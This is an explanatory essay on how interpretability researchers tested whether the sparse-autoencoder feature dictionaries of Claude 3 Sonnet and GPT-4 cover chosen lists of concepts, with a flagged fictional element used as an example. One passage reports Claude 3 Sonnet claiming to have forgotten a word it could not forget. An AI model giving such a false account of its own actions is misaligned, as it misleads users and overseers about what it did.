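# Testing whether feature dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 cover known lists of concepts

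## The two dictionaries and the question a coverage test asks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it reads, it computes long lists of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. One method breaks them down into a very large set of components, called features, in the hope that each stands for something a person would recognise. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to their company's model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) and published up to 34 million features. Some respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to errors in computer code. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) described 16 million features of GPT-4.

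The full set of features from one such exercise is called a dictionary. A coverage test takes a list of concepts chosen in advance, such as the London boroughs or the chemical elements, and checks how many have their own feature. Completeness matters because a dictionary with unknown gaps cannot show that a concept is absent from the model. If a search for a dangerous concept finds no feature, the concept may be missing from the model or only from the dictionary. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it lacks the concept has to rule out the second possibility.

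Both models are old by now. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Anthropic released the version of Claude 3 Sonnet in the study on 4 March 2024. Sonnet was the medium-sized model of its range, so even at the time the test did not involve Anthropic's largest model.

### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes on a given text are its activations. Anthropic and OpenAI both used activations of the residual stream at a single layer, which gives one vector for each token.

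Researchers look for meaningful directions in that vector's space rather than reading its individual coordinates, because nothing in the residual stream makes a coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. Their working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept has a direction and the vector is a sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. A French sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge would then produce a vector that includes some amount of the "French" direction and some amount of the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction.

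A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a model trained on much of the internet uses far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network might store more concepts than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks on synthetic data, in one case giving the network five concepts to store in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. It stored the others too when each concept was absent from most inputs, using directions that overlapped, an arrangement called superposition. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping one, but this interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once.

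That result comes from toy networks. For large models, superposition is a well-supported hypothesis, and Templeton and colleagues assumed it. They also thought it plausible that some concepts are represented by more complex shapes than a single direction.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds, the remaining task is to find the directions without knowing in advance what they are. Both companies used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units chosen out of very many. Anthropic's version starts by rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, $D$. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for a rescaled activation vector and $F$ for the number of features. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

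$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A feature is active when $\mathbf{x}$ lines up with its weights well enough to give a positive result, and is exactly zero otherwise. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

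$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

The column $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ gives the feature's direction in activation space. Call the length of that column $\ell_i$. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

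The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. Its weight is $\lambda$, which was 5 for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The penalty includes the length of the decoder column because training could otherwise avoid it by making every $f_i$ tiny and every column long, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the lab notes that set out the training method, describe including this length as probably the most important change from the company's earlier method.

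*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates recovery with three concepts in two dimensions, a case small enough to work by hand. Each concept has a direction of length 1 in the plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. These directions serve as both encoder weights and decoder columns, and the offsets are zero. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns the original vector exactly. The scheme depends on sparsity, because if all three concepts are present with equal strength, their directions cancel, the vector is zero, and no decoder could tell this input from an empty one.

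In the same example, the penalty also makes activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage. With only the first concept present, an activation of $f$ gives a loss of $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the best activation is therefore 1.5, not the true 2, and at $\lambda = 4$ or above it is zero, so the feature does not activate even though its concept is present. Anthropic's rescaled vectors are much longer than the one in this example, so a $\lambda$ of 5 is less severe than it looks. Templeton and colleagues still believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

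*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the GPT-4 work, uses a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error, without an L1 penalty or the shrinkage it causes.

Neither autoencoder's loss refers to concepts, and neither autoencoder had a list of boroughs or elements to learn from. Both were trained only for compact and accurate reconstruction. Any match between a feature and a human concept is a by-product of that training, so coverage has to be tested.

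Below, "feature" means a unit of a dictionary, as in Anthropic's paper. Gao and colleagues call these units latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) does the same and reserves "feature" for the concept that the model itself operates on.

### What the companies trained

Anthropic trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI trained many dictionaries on GPT-4 and smaller models, and the largest has 16 million features. The counts of live features below follow from the published dictionary sizes and shares of dead features.

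| | Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | middle | five sixths of the way through |
| Features | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | 16 million |
| Dead features | about 2%; 35%; 65% | 7% |
| Live features | about 1 million; 2.7 million; 12 million | about 15 million |
| Active per token | fewer than 300 on average | a fixed number, $k$ |
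| Quality of reconstruction | at least 65% of variance explained | loss of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute |
| Training text | similar to Sonnet's pretraining data | 40 billion tokens, in contexts of 64 tokens |

A feature is dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens, and live otherwise. Gao and colleagues took this definition from Anthropic, so the two companies' figures are comparable. Anthropic's largest dictionary has twice as many features in total as OpenAI's, but fewer live ones.

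Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had worked specifically on this problem. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their experiments. They prevented this mainly by starting each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and by adding a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Anthropic initialized the weights similarly but added no extra loss because, according to the April notes, fewer than 1% of features had died in the company's runs up to then. That low rate evidently did not carry over to the larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

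The definition can also count a working feature as dead if its concept is rare. If a concept turns up once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens has only about a one in ten chance of containing it, so even a good feature for that concept would usually count as dead. "Dead" in these figures therefore means "not seen to activate". Most of the 65% are probably useless, but the sample cannot distinguish them from working features whose concepts it did not contain.

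Both dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the unexplained part may be as much as 35% of the variance. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. These two measures can't be used to rank the dictionaries, but each shows a gap large enough that the dictionary could be missing many concepts the model represents.

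The choice of layer and text limits what a dictionary can find. Anthropic chose the middle of the model because abstract concepts seemed likely to be there, and OpenAI chose a later layer that it expected to be rich in features without being too specialised in predicting the next token. Neither dictionary could find a concept that its model represents only at other layers. Anthropic's training text included no images and no conversations in the format the finished model uses, although many of the features responded to images anyway. OpenAI used contexts of 64 tokens, which is only a few sentences, and Gao and colleagues suspected that this was too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. These differences in set-up would make it hard to attribute a gap between the two companies' coverage results to the models themselves.

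### Three questions about one concept

People easily confuse three questions about a concept such as the London borough of Havering: whether Claude 3 Sonnet has learned about it, whether the model represents it as one direction, and whether this particular dictionary contains a feature for it. A missing feature is not enough evidence that the model hasn't learned about Havering, and a matching feature is not enough to show how the model itself represents it.

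We can test what a model knows from its behaviour, without a feature dictionary. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to list the London boroughs, it listed all of them. It could also name tens of individual streets in many of the areas. Yet in their largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model had listed the other 40% too, so ignorance of those boroughs doesn't explain why they found no features for them.

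However, a model's behaviour does not reveal how it stores what it knows. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can refer to a specific concept by combining several related features. Their example is New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. The model could use a concept represented this way even if the concept had no direction of its own. Sparse autoencoders are not a neutral test of this either, because most mainstream ones assume a linear relation between concepts and activations, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) explains.

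The usual tool for this question is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether a concept is present. If a probe succeeds, the information can be read from the activations, but a failure is harder to interpret. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two rare, independent concepts in opposite directions along one dimension, so that the activation is the first minus the second. A linear probe for either concept can never explain more than half of that concept's variance, however rare the two become. A readout with a ReLU is nearly perfect, because it goes wrong only when both concepts occur together. Someone who relied on the linear probe would wrongly conclude that the network barely represented either concept.

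More recent work also casts doubt on the idea of one feature per concept. *Beyond a Bag of Features* describes experiments that change the meaning of a text in controlled ways and track which dictionary features are active before and after. The changes in active features did not match the changes in meaning as a person would judge them, which suggests that features in natural text do not simply add up concept by concept. The paper presents part of its evidence as preliminary, and it does not show that boroughs or elements lack directions. But it is a reason not to assume that each concept has one direction when a test fails to find a feature.

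*Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A coverage test looks for something close to this, a feature dedicated to the concept, and its result applies only to the dictionary tested. For example, Anthropic's two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain a group of earthquake features near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, while the smallest of the three has nothing corresponding to them in that neighbourhood. The model and layer were the same for all three, so the difference comes from the dictionaries and not from Claude 3 Sonnet.

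Two dictionaries could differ for reasons other than size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns against assuming that a sparse autoencoder reveals the one true set of features. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary that meets certain known conditions, such as having no two directions that are too similar, allows only one sparse description of a given activation, but it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn meet these conditions. The claim "Claude 3 Sonnet has no feature for Havering" is therefore badly formed unless it names the dictionary.

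A positive result also needs care, because a feature that matches a concept is good evidence that the dictionary can pick out the concept but weaker evidence that the model uses that feature's direction. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the presence of information in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Showing that the model uses a direction is near the top of this scale and requires an intervention. Templeton and colleagues did intervene on a number of individual features. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. But neither their coverage test nor OpenAI's included an intervention. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained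 ones on several common evaluations.

Of the three questions, a coverage test directly answers only whether the dictionary contains a feature for a concept. Assessing the knowledge of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 requires a separate test of behaviour, and finding out how the model represents a concept requires probes and interventions in addition to the count.

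## How Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries were checked against lists of concepts

Templeton and colleagues used three steps to check whether a dictionary of as many as 34 million features contained one for a given concept. First, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that ended in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token. They then had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each of the five most active features responds to. Finally, a human rater read the five explanations and judged whether the concept, or some subset of it, was the main point of any of them.

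The published description gives little more detail than that. Each step can produce a false gap, where the test misses a good feature that the dictionary contains, or a false match, where it accepts a feature that is not really dedicated to the concept. To illustrate these errors, suppose there were an element called tavrium, a rare metal used mainly in camera lenses. Tavrium and all the results for it below are fictional.

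### Choosing the list

Besides the London boroughs, Templeton and colleagues used four lists for their measurements, each with 100 to 200 concepts: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They looked for concepts that a single word expresses unambiguously, and for words that varied widely in how often they appear in text, so that they could compare common concepts with rare ones.

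Tavrium meets the first condition because it is one word with no other meaning. Lead does not, because "lead" is also a verb. But chemists know of only 118 elements, so a list of at least 100 must include nearly all of them, and the paper mentions lead as an element whose occurrences were hard to count. Mercury is ambiguous too, since it is also a planet. A prompt with such a name might activate features for the wrong meaning, and the rater would then record a gap caused only by the word's ambiguity.

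Several boroughs, such as Tower Hamlets, would fail the one-word condition, so the borough and element results are not strictly comparable, even for the same dictionary. The paper's appendices do not contain the full lists, the prompts or the explanations, so someone with a dictionary of another model could follow the same method but not repeat the test item by item.

### Confirming that the model knows the items

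Templeton and colleagues checked that Claude 3 Sonnet knew the boroughs, but they report no such check for the elements, cities, animals or foods. The check is unnecessary for well-known items such as copper or Paris, but it matters for the rarest items on each list, which are also the most likely to lack a feature. If Claude 3 Sonnet had never learned about one of these items, a dictionary with no feature for it would describe the model accurately, and counting the missing feature as a gap would make the dictionary look worse than it is.

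A few questions would settle this, such as what tavrium's chemical symbol is and what it is mainly used for. Asking about each item separately is better than asking for the whole list, because a model can reproduce a familiar list while containing little information about some of its items.

### The prompt and its last token

Claude 3 Sonnet processes text from left to right, so its activations on a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The activations on "Richard" can't yet reflect which Richard the text is about. The full name is available at the last token of "Feynman", so that token is a natural place to look for a feature representing him.

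The last token of a name is not always the best place to look for a feature. Suppose the model reads tavrium as two tokens, "tav" and "rium". The second also occurs in "barium" and "aquarium", so features for word endings may be more active there than features for the metal. The model may also need another token or two to assemble the meaning. One of the features for California in Anthropic's smallest dictionary is most active on the text after the word "California". A test that checks only the last token of the name could miss a feature like that and wrongly count the concept as missing from the dictionary.

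The words before the name also matter. "The physicist" indicates which sense of the name is meant, and "The chemical element" would do the same for tavrium. But these words also activate features of their own, for physicists or for chemistry, whatever name follows. Such features take up places among the five and can cause false matches. Feynman is one of the most written-about physicists, so an explanation of a general feature for physicists may well mention him, and the prompt activates that feature.

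A comparison prompt would expose the problem. If a feature is just as active on "The chemical element" followed by a nonsense word, it is not a feature for tavrium. Templeton and colleagues used comparison prompts as a filter in other searches, because the most active features often reflected syntax, punctuation or other incidental details of a prompt. They looked for features that were active on a whole set of prompts about a concept and inactive on "negative" prompts about something else. For the list test, they describe a single prompt per concept and do not mention a filter.

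### The five most active features

The test examines only the five features active on the last token that contribute most to the rebuilt vector. It measures each feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by the length of its direction.

In another part of their work, Templeton and colleagues list the five most active features in the largest dictionary for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The most active was the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. After it came features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases involving "Golden Gate", for the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Most of the other four respond to a word or category that this bridge shares with many other things. With a less famous bridge, the same general features would still be candidates for the top five, and the specific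 feature might be weaker.

For the prompt "The chemical element tavrium", the result might look like this:

| Rank | Claude 3 Sonnet's explanation (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names of chemical elements, especially metals | fails |
| 2 | Scientific words that end in "-ium" | fails |
| 3 | Rare metals used in optical glass, such as tavrium | fails |
| 4 | Definitions in encyclopaedias and textbooks | fails |
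| 5 | Mining and refining of metals | fails |
| 6 | Tavrium | never examined |

The rater would record no feature for tavrium, although the dictionary has one in sixth place.

Strength of activation is also an uncertain guide to which features matter. In a separate experiment, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off features one at a time to see which ones affected the answer, Sacramento. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California had two of the five largest effects but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The example shows that a relevant feature can rank far down the list, but it gives no error rate for the list test, because the ranking covered the whole prompt rather than a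 single token and the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

Examining more features would reduce such misses but would also produce more false matches. If each unrelated explanation had a 2% chance of passing by mistake, a concept with no feature would have a chance of $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%, of appearing covered with five explanations. With twenty explanations, the chance would be about 33%. The 2% is an assumption, because the paper gives no error rate for the rater.

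### The machine-written explanations

The rater judges a feature only through Claude 3 Sonnet's explanation of it. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), one of the first approaches of this kind explained the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a passage, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

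Templeton and colleagues used a similar method. For a random sample of features, they had Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, write the explanations and make the predictions. In the list test, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the explanations, and the paper reports no scores for them.

Explanations of this kind can be too general. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model real passages that activated a feature and had it write new ones that should do the same. When they added an automatically generated description of the feature to the instructions, the new passages became less likely to activate it. After looking at samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise. In the list test, a vague explanation makes a concept look missing when the dictionary does have a feature for it. If the tavrium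 feature had made the top five and Claude 3 Sonnet had described it as "technical terms in materials science", the rater would have had to reject it.

The usual kind of score may not reveal the problem. Knowing that the feature has something to do with materials science is enough to tell a passage about tavrium from random text, so the vague explanation could score almost as well as the exact one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which two language models each write explanations and test the other's on separate articles. Besides random passages, the test includes passages on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. For tavrium these might be passages about other lens metals, which "materials science" would also describe. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to screen explanations, with instructions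 to be wary of vague words such as "things" or "terms", broad lists, and explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence.

Having people write the explanations would not necessarily help. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expert interpretability researchers wrote explanations and could try out prompts and steer the model with the feature. Their explanations scored 58%, against 82% for an automated agent and 84% for Delphi, a widely used software library for this task. A language model scores each explanation by using it to predict where the feature is active, which may favour explanations written in a language model's style. The post treats the result as weak evidence that the quality of the features is the limiting factor, since no wording can describe a muddled feature well.

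Features that are harder to explain may also be less dependable. Training runs that start from different random values produce partly different dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that recurred across runs had noticeably better-scoring explanations than features that did not. Among explanations with good scores, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for non-recurring features and 11.3% of those for recurring ones, so non-recurring features seem to respond to fragments of words more often. A name split into several pieces, like tavrium, is likely to activate such features. Anthropic's results come from one dictionary of each size, so any particular match could depend on a feature that another training run would not have produced.

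### The rater's verdict

Templeton and colleagues illustrate the rater's rule with Richard Feynman. An explanation about mid-20th century physicists does not count as a match for him, even if it gives him as an example, but one about "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" only barely counts. They say most cases were much more clear-cut.

The third explanation for tavrium fails this rule. If Claude 3 Sonnet had written "especially tavrium" instead of "such as tavrium", the explanation would have passed and tavrium would have counted as covered, even though the feature would be the same. The choice of phrase may depend on which passages Claude 3 Sonnet was given, or on chance.

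The rule is more lenient about narrow features, because a feature only has to respond to a subset of the concept. A feature for the price of tavrium would count as a match for tavrium, even if it stayed inactive in every chemistry textbook. This allowance makes sense because a large dictionary can have several narrow features in place of a general one, and a stricter rule would then mark the concept as missing even though the dictionary covers it in detail. But a concept can also count as "covered" when only part of it has a feature, which is less than most readers would assume.

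Researchers usually check how consistently people apply such a rule by having two of them rate the same explanations independently. The paper gives neither the number of raters nor a measure of agreement between them. Its appendix credits one researcher, Hoagy Cunningham, with running the completeness analysis, including labelling the features, which suggests a single rater. London has 32 boroughs, so each changed verdict would move the borough figure by about three percentage points. The paper also mentions no decoys, such as explanations of features from unrelated prompts, which would have shown how often a wrong explanation passes.

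### Specificity and sensitivity

Even if the tavrium feature passes, it may not track tavrium well in ordinary text. Specificity and sensitivity measure how well it does. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. If 1,000 passages mention tavrium, and the feature is active on 300 of them and on 100 other passages, its specificity is 300 out of 400, or 75%, and its sensitivity is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

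The list test gives indirect evidence of specificity, because the explanation summarises passages on which the feature is active. It gives almost no evidence of sensitivity, because the test checks the feature on a single prompt and the explanation would not be based on any of the 700 passages where the feature failed to respond to tavrium.

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity separately, for a few features. They had Claude 3 Opus compare a feature's description with the text on which the feature was active and give a score from 0 to 3:

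- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token.
- 2: it is loosely related to the active text, or related to the text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active text.

Claude 3 Opus scored how well text matched the descriptions of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, using about 1,000 activations per feature. The text matched very well where the features were strongly active. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, and they report no such scores for the features that matched items on their lists.

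In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside researcher objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples. By Anthropic's own scores, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The researcher estimates from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough to justify its name. Templeton and colleagues had argued that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. A commenter on the post likewise suggested weighting each activation by its strength.

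That defence works for the bridge feature, but only partly for the list test. The test compares a feature's activation on a token with those of other features, not with the feature's own maximum. A feature could be among the five most active on "tavrium" while far below its maximum, in the range where its activations are least specific.

### Attempts to measure sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that sensitivity was harder to measure. Measuring it requires text about the concept that does not favour the kind of text that activates the feature. A feature may also stand for something narrower than its name suggests, and so stay inactive on much of that text. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. It was strongly active in each, and no other feature had a higher average activation.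 This is good evidence that the feature is not limited to English, but few mentions of the bridge are as clear as the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article.

Two months after the paper, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried a broader test in Anthropic's July 2024 lab notes. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each of the four concepts was. A feature counted as detecting its concept if it was active anywhere in the snippet. This method only required Claude to recognise a concept in existing text, not to invent representative examples of it.

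About 20 million tokens contained too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so results exist only for the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and tourist attractions. All three were inactive on most of the snippets where their concept was present, including snippets that Claude and people doing spot checks rated as highly relevant. For example, the brain-science feature was inactive throughout a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, and the feature for monuments and tourist attractions was inactive throughout a passage about Angkor Wat.

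Other features filled some of the gaps. One tended to be active very close to the word "brain", often where the main brain-science feature was not. Turner, Jermyn and Batson concluded that several features may represent a broad topic together, and that the sensitivity of one feature is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures a concept. Even with groups of features, they could not account for all the clear instances. Anthropic presents these notes as preliminary, but the result makes the list test less reliable, whether or not it finds a match. A matching feature may miss most mentions of its concept, and several features together may still cover a concept that has no match.

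Names of elements are narrower than "brain sciences", so their features might be more sensitive. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes an easy test for the bridge feature: search a body of text for the exact phrase and record how often the feature is active on it. Templeton and colleagues had already searched text for the names on their lists to count them. They could have measured the sensitivity of every matched feature by running the model and the dictionary on a sample of those passages, but they report no such figures.

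Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity on a larger scale, using dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten also activated it. To check that the new passages were similar, they had people blindly rate a mix of passages that had failed to activate their feature, real examples, and passages written for other features. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature, so most of the failures were due to the features rather than the writing.

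Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. In one of the million-feature dictionaries, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning their explanations predicted their activations well. But 82 of them (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity in all seven types of sparse autoencoder that Tian and colleagues compared. The basic ReLU type, which Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, did worst on Gemma 2 2B, although the comparison between types was noisy.

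These averages are much higher than the July 2024 results would suggest, but the two methods measure different things. Tian and colleagues compared each feature with its own examples, whereas Turner, Jermyn and Batson compared each one with a concept chosen by people. A feature that responds to every mention of tavrium's price and to nothing else would get a perfect score from the first method and a poor one for "tavrium" from the second. A coverage test based on a list also starts with concepts chosen beforehand, so the second method suits it better.

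The Gemma figures also cover only fairly common features. To be included, a feature had to activate at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, or about once in 130,000, and stay active on shortened versions of its examples. In the million-feature dictionaries, 79% of features failed one of these conditions, and a feature for a rare element would almost certainly have failed too.

### Concepts that do not fit on a list

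The prompt has to end in a concept's name, so the procedure needs concepts with established names, such as boroughs, elements, cities, animals and foods. Templeton and colleagues found many of their most interesting features in other ways.

One of these features responds to errors in computer code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and on division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in English prose. A prompt ending in "code error" contains no error, so it might activate only features for the phrase. The researchers identified what the feature responds to by trying one example after another, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. A list of concepts would need a rule for how many entries to give "errors in code".

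A prompt that ends in "deception" can find features for the topic of deception, but a different feature may be active when the model itself deceives someone. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them. In one experiment, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. They write that they might not have predicted this, so a list of concepts drawn up in advance might have left it out.

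Other features have no ordinary name. Some are active at a particular position in a list, whatever the item there, and hardly anyone would think to include such a feature in a list of concepts. Other things have names but are too obscure for any standard list. In the July 2024 notes, Chris Olah of Anthropic writes that Claude has information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, while the dictionary has features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods.

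*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* tested more abstract concepts. Anthropic had published a list of features that might be relevant to safety, including 22 from its smallest dictionary, with descriptions such as "Political revolution" and "Traps or surprise attacks". The post looked for counterparts to these 22 among the listed features of the largest dictionary and found counterparts for seven of them. This is weak evidence of gaps, because Anthropic had listed only a selection of features. A reply to the post estimated an 80% chance that the full dictionary contained at least some of the missing ones, but outsiders could not search it. The test also took its concepts from a dictionary, so it could not reveal a concept that both dictionaries lacked. An independent test for concepts like these needs labelled examples instead of names, which is how OpenAI tested its GPT-4 dictionaries.

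## How GPT-4's dictionaries were checked against labelled datasets

Gao and colleagues checked GPT-4's dictionaries against 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is in Portuguese or whether a person is a journalist. Each task has a dataset of labelled examples. They reasoned that a good dictionary should contain features for things like sentiment and language, so for each task they searched the whole dictionary for the one feature whose value best predicts the labels. They report no test on a list such as the chemical elements or the London boroughs, and these tasks are the closest thing to one in their paper.

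The search needs no written explanations or human raters, so the researchers could repeat it many times while a dictionary was still training.

### The 61 tasks

| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | "living room", "blood pressure", "second derivative" |
| Languages | 9 | English, Greek, Swedish |
| Question answering and common sense | 9 | school science, everyday physics |
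| Facts about people | 8 | six occupations, sex or gender, whether the person is alive |
| Ethics | 4 | justice, virtue |
| News topics | 4 | sports, business |
| Grammar and word meaning | 2 | whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Tone | 2 | product reviews, toxic comments |
| Origin or format | 2 | text written by GPT-2, text in the base64 encoding |

Most of these concepts are broader than the items on Anthropic's lists. A dictionary with a feature for politicians in general, but none for individual politicians, could do well on the occupation task but would fail on a list of politicians' names. Phrases such as "social media" and languages such as French are also common on the internet, whereas Templeton and colleagues deliberately included words that are rare in text. A good result on the 61 tasks is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers rare concepts.

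The final score is an average, so it depends on the mix of tasks. A third of the tasks involve phrases, and recognising a phrase takes little more than spotting two words in a row. Another 13 tasks, on ethics, common sense and question answering, are much more complex. A model may not have a single feature for "this answer to a science question is correct", so a dictionary without one may not be missing anything. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

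### The measure

For each feature and each task, Gao and colleagues fit a logistic probe with a single input, the feature's value $z_i$. The probe multiplies this value by a weight $w$, adds an offset $b$, and turns the result into a probability with the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The label $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A task's score is the lowest average loss that any feature achieves:

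$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. With natural logarithms, the loss on one example is 0.11 if the probe gives the right answer 90% probability, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. A probe can ignore its input and always output 50%, so the score on a dataset with equal numbers of yes and no examples is never above 0.69. The dictionary's overall score is the average over the 61 tasks, and lower is better. With 16 million features, a full run of the test involves nearly a billion probes.

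The formula above comes from the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The first version by Gao and colleagues, from June 2024, omits the minus signs, so taken literally it would give the best score to the probe with the most confidently wrong predictions.

The value $z_i$ is the feature's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before the TopK step. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) explains that this choice is appealing because TopK, with a $k$ of 64, turns almost every value into zero and destroys some of the information a probe could use.

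But using pre-activations also makes the test more lenient. A feature, even a dead one, can have the lowest loss on a task without activating on any of the examples, if its pre-activation tends to be higher for one answer than for the other. A low loss is evidence that one of the encoder's directions picks out the concept, but the feature may not help reconstruct the activations when the concept is present.

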